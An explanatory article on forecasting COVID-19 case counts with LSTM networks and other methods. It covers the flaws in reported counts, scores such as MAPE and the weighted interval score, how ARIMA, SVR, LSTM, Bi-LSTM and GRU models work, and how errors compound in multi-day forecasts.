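# LSTM forecasting of COVID-19 case counts: results, failures and the effect of scarce data

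## Case counts as forecasting data, and how a forecast is scored

From early 2020, health authorities around the world published running counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and researchers tried to forecast them. Many used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence, such as daily case counts, one step at a time and keeps a record of what came earlier. The method needs no theory of how a disease spreads, because the researcher feeds in recent counts and the network returns a forecast of the next ones. Papers usually compared the LSTM with older methods, such as ARIMA, a linear model that predicts a series from its own recent values and errors, and support vector regression (SVR), which fits a function to past values and ignores errors below a set tolerance. Many reported that the LSTM was more accurate. Results were much less favourable, for neural networks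 and other methods alike, when teams published their forecasts before the outcome was known.

The reliability of either set of results depends partly on the case counts, which are a poor record of infections, and partly on how researchers scored the forecasts.

### What the counts record

A reported case is a person whom a health authority has counted, normally after a positive test. The Johns Hopkins University dashboard also included "presumptive" positives among its confirmed cases, according to a copy of its notes in ReachMD's *covid 19 tracking*. These were people who had tested positive locally and were still waiting for confirmation. A reported death is one that an authority attributes to the disease. Some US agencies later removed "probable" deaths from their totals, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and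 colleagues, 2022). Recoveries are the least reliable of the published figures. Outside China, they were estimates based on local media reports and may have been far below the true number. Active cases equal confirmed cases minus recoveries and deaths, so any error in the recoveries also affects the active count.

The standard source for all of these was Johns Hopkins University's *COVID-19 Data Repository*. According to *Recognizing the importance of COVID-19 data wrangling*, the repository's founders, Dong and Gardner, first drew on a single Chinese website, but by July 2020 their team was gathering reports from more than 3,500 locations and updating the dashboard hourly. Software scraped the websites, and people checked the results. The repository's listed sources include the World Health Organization (WHO), national ministries, newspapers and individual Texas counties.

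The Johns Hopkins series starts on 22 January 2020, according to NYU Data Catalog's *Johns Hopkins University COVID-19 Data Repository*, and stops on 10 March 2023. By the end of April 2020, it had 100 daily values for each country. A paper written that May could use no more than these to train a model on any one country, and for many countries the first several weeks are zeros.

Other compilers reported different counts. *Consistency of Daily Number of Reported COVID-19 Cases in 191 Countries* (2025) divided the Johns Hopkins figure for each day by the WHO figure for the same day. The average ratio was within 10% of 1 in only 60 of the 191 countries. For example, Johns Hopkins reported 264 new cases in Afghanistan on 31 March 2022, while the WHO reported 220. No third record exists to show which was right. When Johns Hopkins stopped reporting, Our World in Data, another popular source, replaced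 its entire series with the WHO's weekly figures. A researcher who downloads that series today to repeat a 2021 paper may therefore not get the numbers the paper used.

### Why reports depart from infections

Most infections were never counted. Russell, Golding and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections*, estimated the share of symptomatic cases each country was detecting. They assumed that about 1.4% of symptomatic cases end in death, and took a higher ratio of deaths to reported cases as a sign of missed cases. For March 2020, they estimated that detection ranged from 2.4% in Bangladesh to almost 100% in Chile. Heavy testing did not ensure high detection. Over two weeks that month, the UK carried out 80 tests for every new case it found, about three times the European average, but detected only an estimated 3% to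 10% of symptomatic cases. The method depends on accurate death counts, but antibody surveys, which can detect past infections in people who were never tested at the time, also suggest that many infections were missed. Bergeri, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, put the ratio of infections to confirmed cases in mid-2021 at around 2 to 1 in the rich countries of Europe and the Americas and at over 100 to 1 in Africa.

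The share of infections detected changed over time, and in many countries it fell as the first wave peaked. A constant share would have done forecasts little harm, because reported cases would still have risen and fallen in step with infections. If infections double from 10,000 to 20,000 a week while detection halves from 10% to 5%, reported cases stay at 1,000. A model trained only on reports cannot distinguish this growth from a stalled epidemic.

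The dates are also a problem, because CSSE, the Johns Hopkins centre behind the repository, dated each case, death and recovery by when it was first reported, which is days or weeks after the infection. The delay also varies with the day of the week. Gallagher, Creswell and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and attribution of weekly periodic biases in global epidemiological time series*, divided each day's count by the average of the seven days around it for 200 countries. The most common pattern was low counts on Saturday and Sunday, offset by higher counts on weekdays. In Israel, where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday, counts were low on those days instead. The UK published deaths both by date of report and by the date on the death certificate, which allowed a direct test of whether deaths themselves followed a weekly cycle. Gallagher and colleagues found a strong cycle by date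 of report but no evidence of one by date of death. Bergman and colleagues (2020), in *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data*, had reached the same conclusion about deaths in New York City and Los Angeles. Testing also varies with the day of the week. *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data* found that reports of tests in one Massachusetts county were 2 to 2.3 times more likely on a weekday than on a Sunday.

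The weekend dip in case counts reflects office hours, so an LSTM that learns it has learned a reporting pattern. This pattern is still useful for predicting tomorrow's published figure. Researchers often smooth out the dip with a seven-day average instead, but the average is slower to show a turn in the trend.

Finally, authorities revised published figures. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, compared the first figures for US states with those on file in April 2022 and found later changes in 17% of the weeks, across 43 of 51 jurisdictions. Some agencies uploaded a large backlog on a single day, which looks like a sudden outbreak. Others changed their definition of a case. When Lopez and colleagues reran their evaluation of US forecasts without the revised weeks, the results hardly changed, so revisions may matter less than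 their frequency suggests, at least for weekly state totals. Daily figures are more exposed because they aren't averaged over a week.

### Cumulative and daily counts

The repository published cumulative counts, the running total of everyone reported so far. Users obtained daily counts by subtraction. If $C_t$ is the total on day $t$, the new cases that day are

$$y_t = C_t - C_{t-1}.$$

When an agency corrects a total downwards, the subtraction gives a negative number of new cases, which evaluators usually discard.

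A forecast can look more accurate when it is scored on cumulative cases than on daily cases. In a country with a million cases to date and 10,000 new ones each day, a forecast of zero new cases tomorrow misses the cumulative count by about 1% and the daily count by 100%. Over longer periods, however, daily errors add up in the cumulative count. A forecast that is 1,000 cases too low every day for two weeks leaves the total 14,000 short.

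### Growth by multiplication

The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one infected person goes on to infect. Epidemiologists write $R_t$ for its value at time $t$, given the behaviour and immunity of the population at that moment. Each round of infection multiplies the one before it, so if $R$ stays constant, $I_0$ infections become

$$I_n = I_0 \times R^{\,n}$$

after $n$ rounds. With $R = 1.5$, 100 infections become 759 after five rounds. With $R = 0.8$ they become 33. An epidemic grows while $R_t$ is above 1 and shrinks while it is below, and Lopez and colleagues used estimates of $R_t$ in just this way to sort weeks into rising and falling phases.

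Small errors in $R$ compound over successive rounds of infection. If a forecaster sets $R$ at 1.65 when it is really 1.5, an error of 10%, the forecast starting from 100 cases is 1,223 after five rounds instead of 759, an error of 61%. At roughly five days per round, that takes less than a month. $R_t$ also changes over time. It falls when people stay at home, and it can jump when a more infectious variant arrives. Past counts give some delayed information about $R_t$, but none about a lockdown that a government has yet to announce. Other inputs, such as mobility or policy data, might fill that gap. A series too short to learn from is a separate problem, though it can produce the same bad forecast.

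### Setting up the test

A forecast is an unconditional statement about data that will come in later. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, distinguish it from a scenario projection, which describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. Missing the outcome therefore always counts against a forecast, but counts against a projection only if its assumptions came true.

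The forecast horizon is the time between the last observation and the date being forecast, and it must be defined precisely. For a US forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, "one week ahead" meant the deaths reported from Sunday 11 October to Saturday 17 October. Papers on daily forecasting often use a horizon of one day, which is far easier than forecasting two or four weeks ahead.

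Every forecast needs something to beat. The simplest rival is the persistence baseline, which repeats the latest observed value at every horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = y_t.$$

Here $h$ is the horizon and the hat marks a forecast. The baseline in the US evaluations applied this method to weekly counts and based its uncertainty range on the size of past week-to-week changes. Persistence needs no training and is hard to beat when counts change slowly, but it fails when they change quickly, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

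Researchers who test a model on past data must keep some of that data out of training. In a chronological split, they train the model on the earlier part of the series and test it on the period that follows, which imitates forecasting. In a random split, they draw the test days at random from the whole series. Most test days then have training days on both sides, so predicting them is closer to filling gaps in a known curve.

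### Scoring a single number

Most LSTM papers forecast a single number for each day and report one or more of four measures. With outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_N$, their mean $\bar{y}$, and forecasts $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_N$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |y_i - \hat{y}_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

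The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and the coefficient of determination ($R^2$, no relation to the reproduction number) are

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{y_i}\right|, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

MAE and RMSE are both measured in cases, so neither is suitable for comparing forecast accuracy between countries with very different case counts, such as Iceland and India. RMSE squares the errors before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. Errors of 10, 10, 10 and 50 give an MAE of 20 and an RMSE of 26.5.

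MAPE does, since it is a percentage, but it divides the error by the actual count, so it can become very large when counts are small and is undefined when a count is zero, as Florida's was on 27 November 2021. It also makes forecasts of cumulative counts look better than they are, for the reason given in the example of the million cases.

$R^2$ compares the model's errors with those of a forecast that gives the test-period average every day. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. A cumulative series rises steadily, so many of its values are far from the average, and even a poor forecast can score close to 1.

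These figures mean little without the same figure for the persistence baseline, which repeats the last value, on the same days. A forecast with an MAE of 500 cases is impressive if the baseline's MAE is 2,000, but useless if it is 300.

### Scoring a range

A hospital deciding how many beds to keep free needs to know how wrong a forecast could be, so public health agencies ask for prediction intervals. An 80% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Prediction interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals. If only half the outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, the forecaster was overconfident.

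Coverage on its own is easy to satisfy. Someone who gives a range from zero to the entire population four times out of five, and an absurd range the fifth time, achieves perfect 80% coverage and tells nobody anything. A useful score has to charge for width as well. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend the interval score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$ and an outcome $y$, it is

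$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\; y - u).$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The other two are zero if the outcome falls inside the interval, and otherwise add a penalty that grows with the outcome's distance from it. A lower score is better.

In their mortality evaluation, Cramer and colleagues illustrate the interval score with a 50% interval from 40 to 60 deaths. Since $\alpha = 0.5$, each death by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds $2/0.5 = 4$ points to the score. The table adds an outcome inside the interval and a more cautious forecaster for comparison.

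| 50% interval | Outcome | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 to 60 | 30 | 20 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 60 |
| 25 to 75 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 to 75 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Over the two outcomes, the narrow interval averages 40 and the wide one 50, even though the wide one contained both outcomes. A 50% interval ought to miss half the time. (Cramer and colleagues call the penalty for an outcome of 30 an underprediction penalty, but the forecast was too high.) The penalty for a miss is larger when the forecaster states a higher confidence level. For a 95% interval, where $\alpha = 0.05$, each death outside the interval adds 40 points.

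The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \tfrac{1}{2}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

US death forecasts used 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. Case forecasts used only three, because teams had to supply them for more than 3,000 counties. With no intervals, WIS reduces to the absolute error, so it amounts to an MAE that also accounts for stated uncertainty. Bracher and colleagues stress that WIS is a proper score, meaning forecasters cannot expect to score better by reporting anything other than what they believe. *EpiFlow* (2026), on forecasting from wastewater, calls WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 intervals.

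WIS is in units of cases or deaths, so it rises with the size of the outbreak, and a team that skipped the worst weeks would look better than it was. Relative WIS corrects for this. For each pair of models, evaluators divide one's average WIS by the other's, counting only the forecasts that both made. A model's skill $\theta_i$ is the geometric mean of its ratios against all $M$ models, which evaluators then divide by the baseline's own skill:

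$$\theta_i = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\overline{\text{WIS}}_i}{\overline{\text{WIS}}_j}\right)^{1/M}, \qquad \text{relative WIS}_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

A value of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline. If the baseline is persistence, a value above 1 means that repeating last week's number would have been more accurate. *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA as its baseline, so a 0.8 there means 20% less error than ARIMA and is not equivalent to a 0.8 against persistence.

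### Retrospective and real-time forecasts

Researchers make retrospective forecasts after the outcome is known and real-time forecasts before it is known. Nearly all LSTM papers on COVID-19 are retrospective. A major advantage of this approach is that researchers can control what changes between runs. They can run the same network on the same weeks with and without mobility data, or with 100 and then 400 days of training history, and attribute the difference in error to that change.

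The weakness of a retrospective test is that the researcher already knows how the epidemic went. Even with a chronological split, someone can try twenty networks and publish the one that happened to do best on the test period, or pick a country and a month that suit the method. The model also usually trains on corrected data that nobody had at the time. Researchers can reduce this last problem by giving the model only the version of the data that existed on each forecast date. A retrospective comparison can therefore be good evidence that an input or a longer history helps, but poor evidence of how accurate the model would have been in use.

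Real-time forecasts show how well a model performs in actual use. Public hubs collected these forecasts from many teams and recorded when each was submitted, so the data "are not subject to retrospective biases", as Cramer, Huang and colleagues put it. It is hard to tell from these forecasts why one model beat another, because teams differed in their data, methods and amount of manual adjustment all at once, and some changed their models midway. Cramer and colleagues, in the mortality evaluation, warn that such differences would confound any attempt to credit a single feature. Lopez and colleagues call for ablation studies, which rerun a model with one part removed, on stable retrospective data.

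## How ARIMA, support vector regression, LSTM, bidirectional LSTM and GRU make a forecast

All five methods learn a rule that predicts the next count from recent ones, then apply it to the latest data. ARIMA restricts the rule to a weighted sum with a few coefficients. The others allow nonlinear rules, which could in principle describe an epidemic better, but they have more to estimate from the same short series.

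### Windows of past counts

SVR and the neural networks learn from examples, each with an input and a correct answer. Researchers create the examples by sliding a window along the series. With daily counts of 100, 120, 150, 180 and 210, a three-day window gives two examples: (100, 120, 150) with the answer 180, and (120, 150, 180) with the answer 210. A six-day window gives 94 examples from a 100-day series. Neighbouring windows share all but one of their values, so the 94 examples contain much less information than 94 independent ones would.

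Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2022) describe a typical set-up in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*. They averaged daily cases over three days and divided them by the highest daily count in the data, which put every value between 0 and 1. Each window had six values spaced two days apart, so it covered 11 days. The scaling is necessary because neural networks pass their inputs through S-shaped curves that are almost flat for large numbers. Without it, 50,000 cases and 100,000 cases would produce nearly the same output from these curves.

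### ARIMA

ARIMA needs no windows, because it models the whole series directly. A textbook chapter on O'Reilly's website defines an ARIMA process as one that becomes a stationary autoregressive-moving average process after $d$ rounds of differencing. A stationary series has no trend, and it varies by about the same amount throughout. Case counts in an epidemic are rarely stationary, but their day-to-day changes may come closer. Differencing once ($d=1$) replaces each count with its change since the day before:

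$$u_t = y_t - y_{t-1}.$$

The model then predicts the change from the last $p$ changes and the last $q$ errors:

$$u_t = c + \phi_1 u_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p u_{t-p} + e_t + \theta_1 e_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q e_{t-q}.$$

The terms with $\phi$ are the autoregressive part, and those with $\theta$ are the "moving average" part, which is unrelated to the seven-day average that health agencies publish. Each $e$ is the model's forecast error on one day, so the $\theta$ terms adjust the next forecast for recent errors.

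Suppose cases over three days were 1,000, 1,100 and 1,180, and the fitted model has $p=d=q=1$, $\phi_1=0.5$, $\theta_1=0.2$ and no constant. The latest change was 80, which adds $0.5 \times 80 = 40$ to the forecast. If the model had forecast 1,150 for the third day, it was 30 too low, which adds $0.2 \times 30 = 6$. The forecast for the fourth day is $1{,}180 + 40 + 6 = 1{,}226$.

For later days, the model uses its own forecasts as data and sets all future errors to zero, as notes from Lancaster University explain. The rise of 46 is followed by rises of 23 and 11.5, each half the one before, and the forecasts level off at 1,272. With a constant in the equation, they would approach a sloping straight line instead. Neither shape resembles the exponential growth of an unchecked epidemic. A forecaster can get exponential growth by taking logarithms first, since a constant daily change in the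 logarithm is a constant percentage change in cases. However, the logarithm of zero is undefined, and days with zero cases were common in early 2020.

The persistence baseline, which forecasts that the next count will equal the latest one, is an ARIMA model with $d=1$, $p=q=0$ and no constant. With $d=2$ instead, a model of cumulative counts forecasts that the total will rise tomorrow by as much as it rose today, which is persistence for daily cases. If an ARIMA model is less accurate than persistence, its extra coefficients have therefore not improved the forecast.

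Forecasters choose $d$ first. Nau, in *Slides on ARIMA models*, recommends differencing the series, and perhaps taking logarithms, until it looks stationary. Forecasters then check how strongly the series correlates with its own earlier values, which suggests how many terms to include. After fitting the model, they check whether its errors still contain a pattern. If so, the model may need more terms.

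Many COVID-19 papers replaced some of this judgement with a formula. Devaraj, Madurai Elavarasan and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting of COVID-19 cases using Deep learning models*, preferred the model with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimated parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. Each extra coefficient adds 2 to the AIC, so it has to improve the fit enough to offset that increase. AIC can compare values of $p$ and $q$ but not values of $d$, because differencing changes the data the model fits. The `auto.arima` function in the programming language R selects $p$, $d$ and $q$ automatically, according to the textbook section *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*.

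ARIMA can work with little data because it has so few coefficients. O'Reilly's *Forecasting*, another chapter of the textbook, notes that errors in the coefficients have little effect on forecasts unless there are few data points. The greater risk in an epidemic is that the right coefficients change when a lockdown begins or a new variant spreads.

### Support vector regression

The researcher sets SVR's tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the method charges a fitted function $f$ only for the part of each error that exceeds it:

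$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; |y - f(x)| - \varepsilon).$$

If support vector regression has a tolerance of 50 cases, a forecast of 1,000 adds nothing to the loss when the actual count is 1,040 and adds 70 when it is 1,120. This can suit case counts, because a difference of a few dozen may reflect only when a laboratory sent its results. Beyond that tolerance, the loss grows linearly with the error rather than with its square, so a single backlog has less influence than it would under least squares.

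Many functions may stay within the tolerance, and SVR prefers the flattest. For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\; |y_i - f(x_i)| - \varepsilon).$$

The first term penalises steep functions. The researcher sets $C$, and a larger value makes the function follow the training data more closely.

To fit a curve, SVR compares the current window with past ones through a kernel $K$, a formula that works as a measure of similarity. The forecast is

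$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x) + b,$$

where each $x_i$ is a training window. Windows whose errors were smaller than the tolerance get $a_i = 0$ and drop out of the sum. The remaining windows are the "support vectors" of the name. The two kernels most relevant here are the polynomial and the radial:

$$K_{\text{poly}}(x,x') = (\gamma\, x\cdot x' + r)^m, \qquad K_{\text{radial}}(x,x') = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x-x'\rVert^2).$$

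The choice of kernel matters most when cases rise above anything in the training data. A polynomial kernel of degree 3 makes the forecast a cubic function of past counts, so if the counts double, the cubic part grows eightfold. With a radial kernel, the forecast falls back to the constant $b$ once the current window is far from every training window, even in the middle of a surge. This happens because the weights shrink quickly with distance. With $\gamma = 1$, a training window at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, while one at distance 3 has a weight of 0.0001. Poor results for SVR in a growing epidemic may therefore be due to the kernel or its settings, and aren't necessarily evidence that neural networks are better.

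### Recurrent networks and vanishing gradients

A recurrent neural network, the family to which the LSTM belongs, stores its record of earlier values in a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each step. In the simplest version, the new state depends on the current input $x_t$ and the previous state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ start at random values. Training compares the network's forecasts with the true values and calculates the gradients, which are the rates at which the error changes as each weight changes. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

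Training measures how an early input affected the forecast by working back through every later step and multiplying by another factor at each one. If the factor is 0.5, the influence of a value 14 steps back shrinks to $0.5^{14}$, or 0.00006, and the model can hardly learn from it. *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes the vanishing gradient as this exponential shrinking. If the factor is 1.5, the influence grows to 292, and a single update can change the weights far too much. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with such exploding gradients by scaling down any gradient whose overall size passes a threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) report in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that they are also more common,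 and that short-term effects hide the long-term ones.

### The LSTM cell

The LSTM solves much of this problem with a second set of numbers, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates mainly by addition. Three gates control the updates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current input and its previous output, using the S-shaped sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the standard form without "peephole" connections, which some versions add to let the gates depend directly on the cell state, the equations are

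$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t && \text{new cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{output}
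\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit multiplies its own numbers. A layer with 32 units has 32 cell states, each with its own three gates.

Take a single unit with an old cell state of 0.4. Its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.3, its candidate is 0.6 and its output gate is 0.5. The unit keeps 90% of the old state and adds 30% of the candidate:

$$c_t = 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54.$$

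The LSTM unit outputs half of tanh(0.54), or about 0.25. At the next step, 0.54 becomes the old cell state and 0.25 becomes an input to all three gates and the candidate. None of these numbers has a fixed meaning such as "infections" or "growth rate", because training adjusts the weights only to reduce the forecast error.

Along the direct path from one cell state to the next, the gradient is multiplied only by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.9, about 23% of the gradient remains after 14 steps, and at 0.99 about 87% remains. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the cell state doesn't change. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes this as trapping a value in the cell, and explains that the error can flow back along the same path over many steps without vanishing or exploding.

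Chandra and colleagues print the cell update with a sigmoid around the sum, which the standard LSTM does not have. The slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25, so it would shrink the gradient at least fourfold at every step and bring back the vanishing gradients that the cell is designed to prevent. The mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the software.

The original LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate, which researchers added in 2000. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, later tested which parts the network needs. They compared the usual design with eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, in 5,400 training runs. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate and the tanh on the output were the most critical parts. It is uncertain how far these results apply to case counts, because the networks had much more data to train on. Their smallest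 dataset had 229 pieces of music for training, averaging 61 time steps each, or about 14,000 steps in total, while a single country had 100 days of data at the end of April 2020.

The LSTM's main advantage, handling long sequences, may also matter less in this application. Chandra and colleagues introduce it as a solution for sequences of hundreds or thousands of steps, but their own windows have six. They set the cell state to zero at the start. If the software does this for each new window, as is usual, then when the network forecasts from this week's counts, it can use information about last year's wave only if training has built it into the weights.

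### From the cell to a number of cases

After the LSTM processes the last value in the window, an output layer takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs and adds a constant. Multiplying by the scaling factor converts the result back into a number of cases. Researchers can also stack LSTM layers, so that each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs. Devaraj and colleagues tested both stacked and single-layer LSTMs, and the basic LSTM of Chandra and colleagues had two layers of 32 units each.

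The output of every unit lies between −1 and 1, so the forecast has an upper limit that depends on the weights of the output layer. *xLSTM* (2024), which proposes an extended design, notes that the cell state would be unbounded without this final step that limits its range. The forecast's upper limit may be well above the highest count in the training data, but the network has no training examples in that range. India's first wave peaked at 97,894 daily cases and its second at 401,078. A network trained on the first wave alone would have received inputs about four times as large as any in its training data. Training on daily changes or growth rates can reduce this problem, for the same reason that differencing helps ARIMA.

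Two runs of the same network on the same data give different forecasts because the weights start at random. Training often adds more randomness through dropout, which switches off some units at each update so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Chandra and colleagues used a dropout rate of 20%, repeated every experiment 30 times, and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval. This is good practice, but the interval shows how much the result depends on the starting weights. It isn't a prediction interval for cases, so it could be narrow even if all 30 forecasts missed the next wave.

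### Reading the window in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) runs two LSTMs over the same window, one from the oldest value to the newest and the other in reverse. An output layer combines their results. Greff and colleagues used this design for speech and handwriting, where the whole recording is available before the network labels any part of it. A sound in the middle of a word is easier to identify when the sounds before and after it are available.

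The backward pass of a bidirectional LSTM uses no future data as long as the input window ends before the target day. If the window runs from Monday to Saturday and the target is Sunday, the backward LSTM processes the counts from Saturday back to Monday, without Sunday's count. Future data would enter only if the window extended to the target day or beyond, or if the researcher had already mixed later counts into earlier ones, for example with a seven-day average centred on each date.

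The benefit is therefore less obvious for forecasting than for speech. The backward LSTM reads the same values from newest to oldest, so it receives no new information. It also doubles the number of weights in the layer. It may still help if the reversed order makes some pattern easier to learn, but there is no strong reason to expect this for a window of six counts.

### GRU

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) as a simpler alternative to the LSTM. It has no separate cell state and only two gates, an update gate $z_t$ and a reset gate $r_t$. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, with bias terms added, the equations are

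$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)\\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. When it is close to 0, the unit behaves as if the current value were the first in the window. The update gate then blends the old state with the candidate. With an old state of 0.4, a candidate of 0.6 and an update gate of 0.3, the new state is $0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46$. (Cho and colleagues define the update gate the other way round, so their 0.7 is this 0.3.)

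In a GRU, the shares of the old state and the candidate always add up to 1, so it cannot keep 90% of its old state while adding 30% of the candidate, as the LSTM unit in the earlier example did. A GRU also has no output gate, so it always passes its full state to the rest of the network.

It is unclear whether the LSTM or the GRU is better. *Understanding LSTM* (2019), a tutorial, cites evidence that the GRU performs better on nearly all tasks except language modelling. Chung and colleagues compared networks with nearly equal numbers of weights, for example 46 GRU units against 36 LSTM units. The GRU did better on three of four music datasets, but by small margins, and each network did better on one of two speech datasets. They concluded that the choice may depend on the data. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes the GRU as easier to train and more memory-efficient, which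 is a reasonable argument for trying it when data is scarce.

### Counting the weights

An LSTM layer calculates four things: three gates and a candidate. With $h$ units and $d$ inputs per time step, each calculation needs $h \times d$ weights for the inputs, $h \times h$ for the previous outputs, and $h$ constants. (Here $d$ has nothing to do with differencing.) The total is

$$4\,(h(h+d)+h).$$

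A GRU layer has three such calculations, so it needs three quarters as many weights as an LSTM layer. The table gives the number of weights for 32 units and a single input, the daily count, excluding the small output layer. For ARIMA and SVR, it uses the earlier examples, with a constant added to the ARIMA model.

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA with $p=d=q=1$ | $p+q$, plus a constant | 3 |
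| SVR with 94 windows | at most one per window, plus a constant | at most 95 |
| GRU layer | $3(h(h+d)+h)$ | 3,264 |
| LSTM layer | $4(h(h+d)+h)$ | 4,352 |
| Bi-LSTM layer | $8(h(h+d)+h)$ | 8,704 |

Some software stores a second set of constants and reports slightly higher totals. A second LSTM layer has more weights than the first because it takes 32 inputs per step instead of one. It adds 8,320 weights, which brings the two-layer network of Chandra and colleagues to about 12,800, trained on 396 days of data.

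The number of weights depends mostly on the number of units. Doubling the units from 32 to 64 raises the LSTM's total from 4,352 to 16,896, while each additional input to the 32-unit network, such as mobility or the case counts of a neighbouring state, adds only 128. A researcher worried about scarce data would therefore reduce the number of weights far more by using fewer units than by leaving out an input. In practice, a network is less flexible than its total suggests, because dropout and stopping the training early both limit how closely it can fit the data.

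### Forecasting several days ahead

A model that forecasts one day ahead can forecast two weeks ahead if it uses its own forecasts as inputs. This is the recursive strategy. With a window of $L$ days, the first two steps are

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = f(y_t, \dots, y_{t-L+1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+2} = f(\hat{y}_{t+1}, y_t, \dots, y_{t-L+2}).$$

*A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) points out that once the horizon is longer than the window, every input is itself a forecast. With a six-day window, this happens from day seven onward. Any error in the first forecast enters the second, and the errors in both enter the third.

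Growth makes this worse, because a small error in the daily growth rate compounds, as an error in the reproduction number does. If cases grow by 5% a day but the model has learned 6%, its forecast is only about 1% too high after one day, so the model would look excellent in a test of one-day forecasts. The same forecast is 14% too high after 14 days and 77% after 60.

*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) argues that even a minor bias leads to exponential divergence over many daily steps. For the error in case counts, that is true while cases are growing but not while they are falling. If cases fall by 5% a day and the model predicts 4%, a forecast starting from 1,000 cases is 77 too high after 14 days but only 40 too high after 60. The percentage error keeps growing, but the error in cases eventually shrinks because both the actual and forecast counts approach zero. Recursive forecasts are therefore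 most dangerous at the start of a wave, when cases are growing.

A direct forecast avoids feeding errors back by training a separate model for each horizon:

$$\hat{y}_{t+k} = f_k(y_t, \dots, y_{t-L+1}).$$

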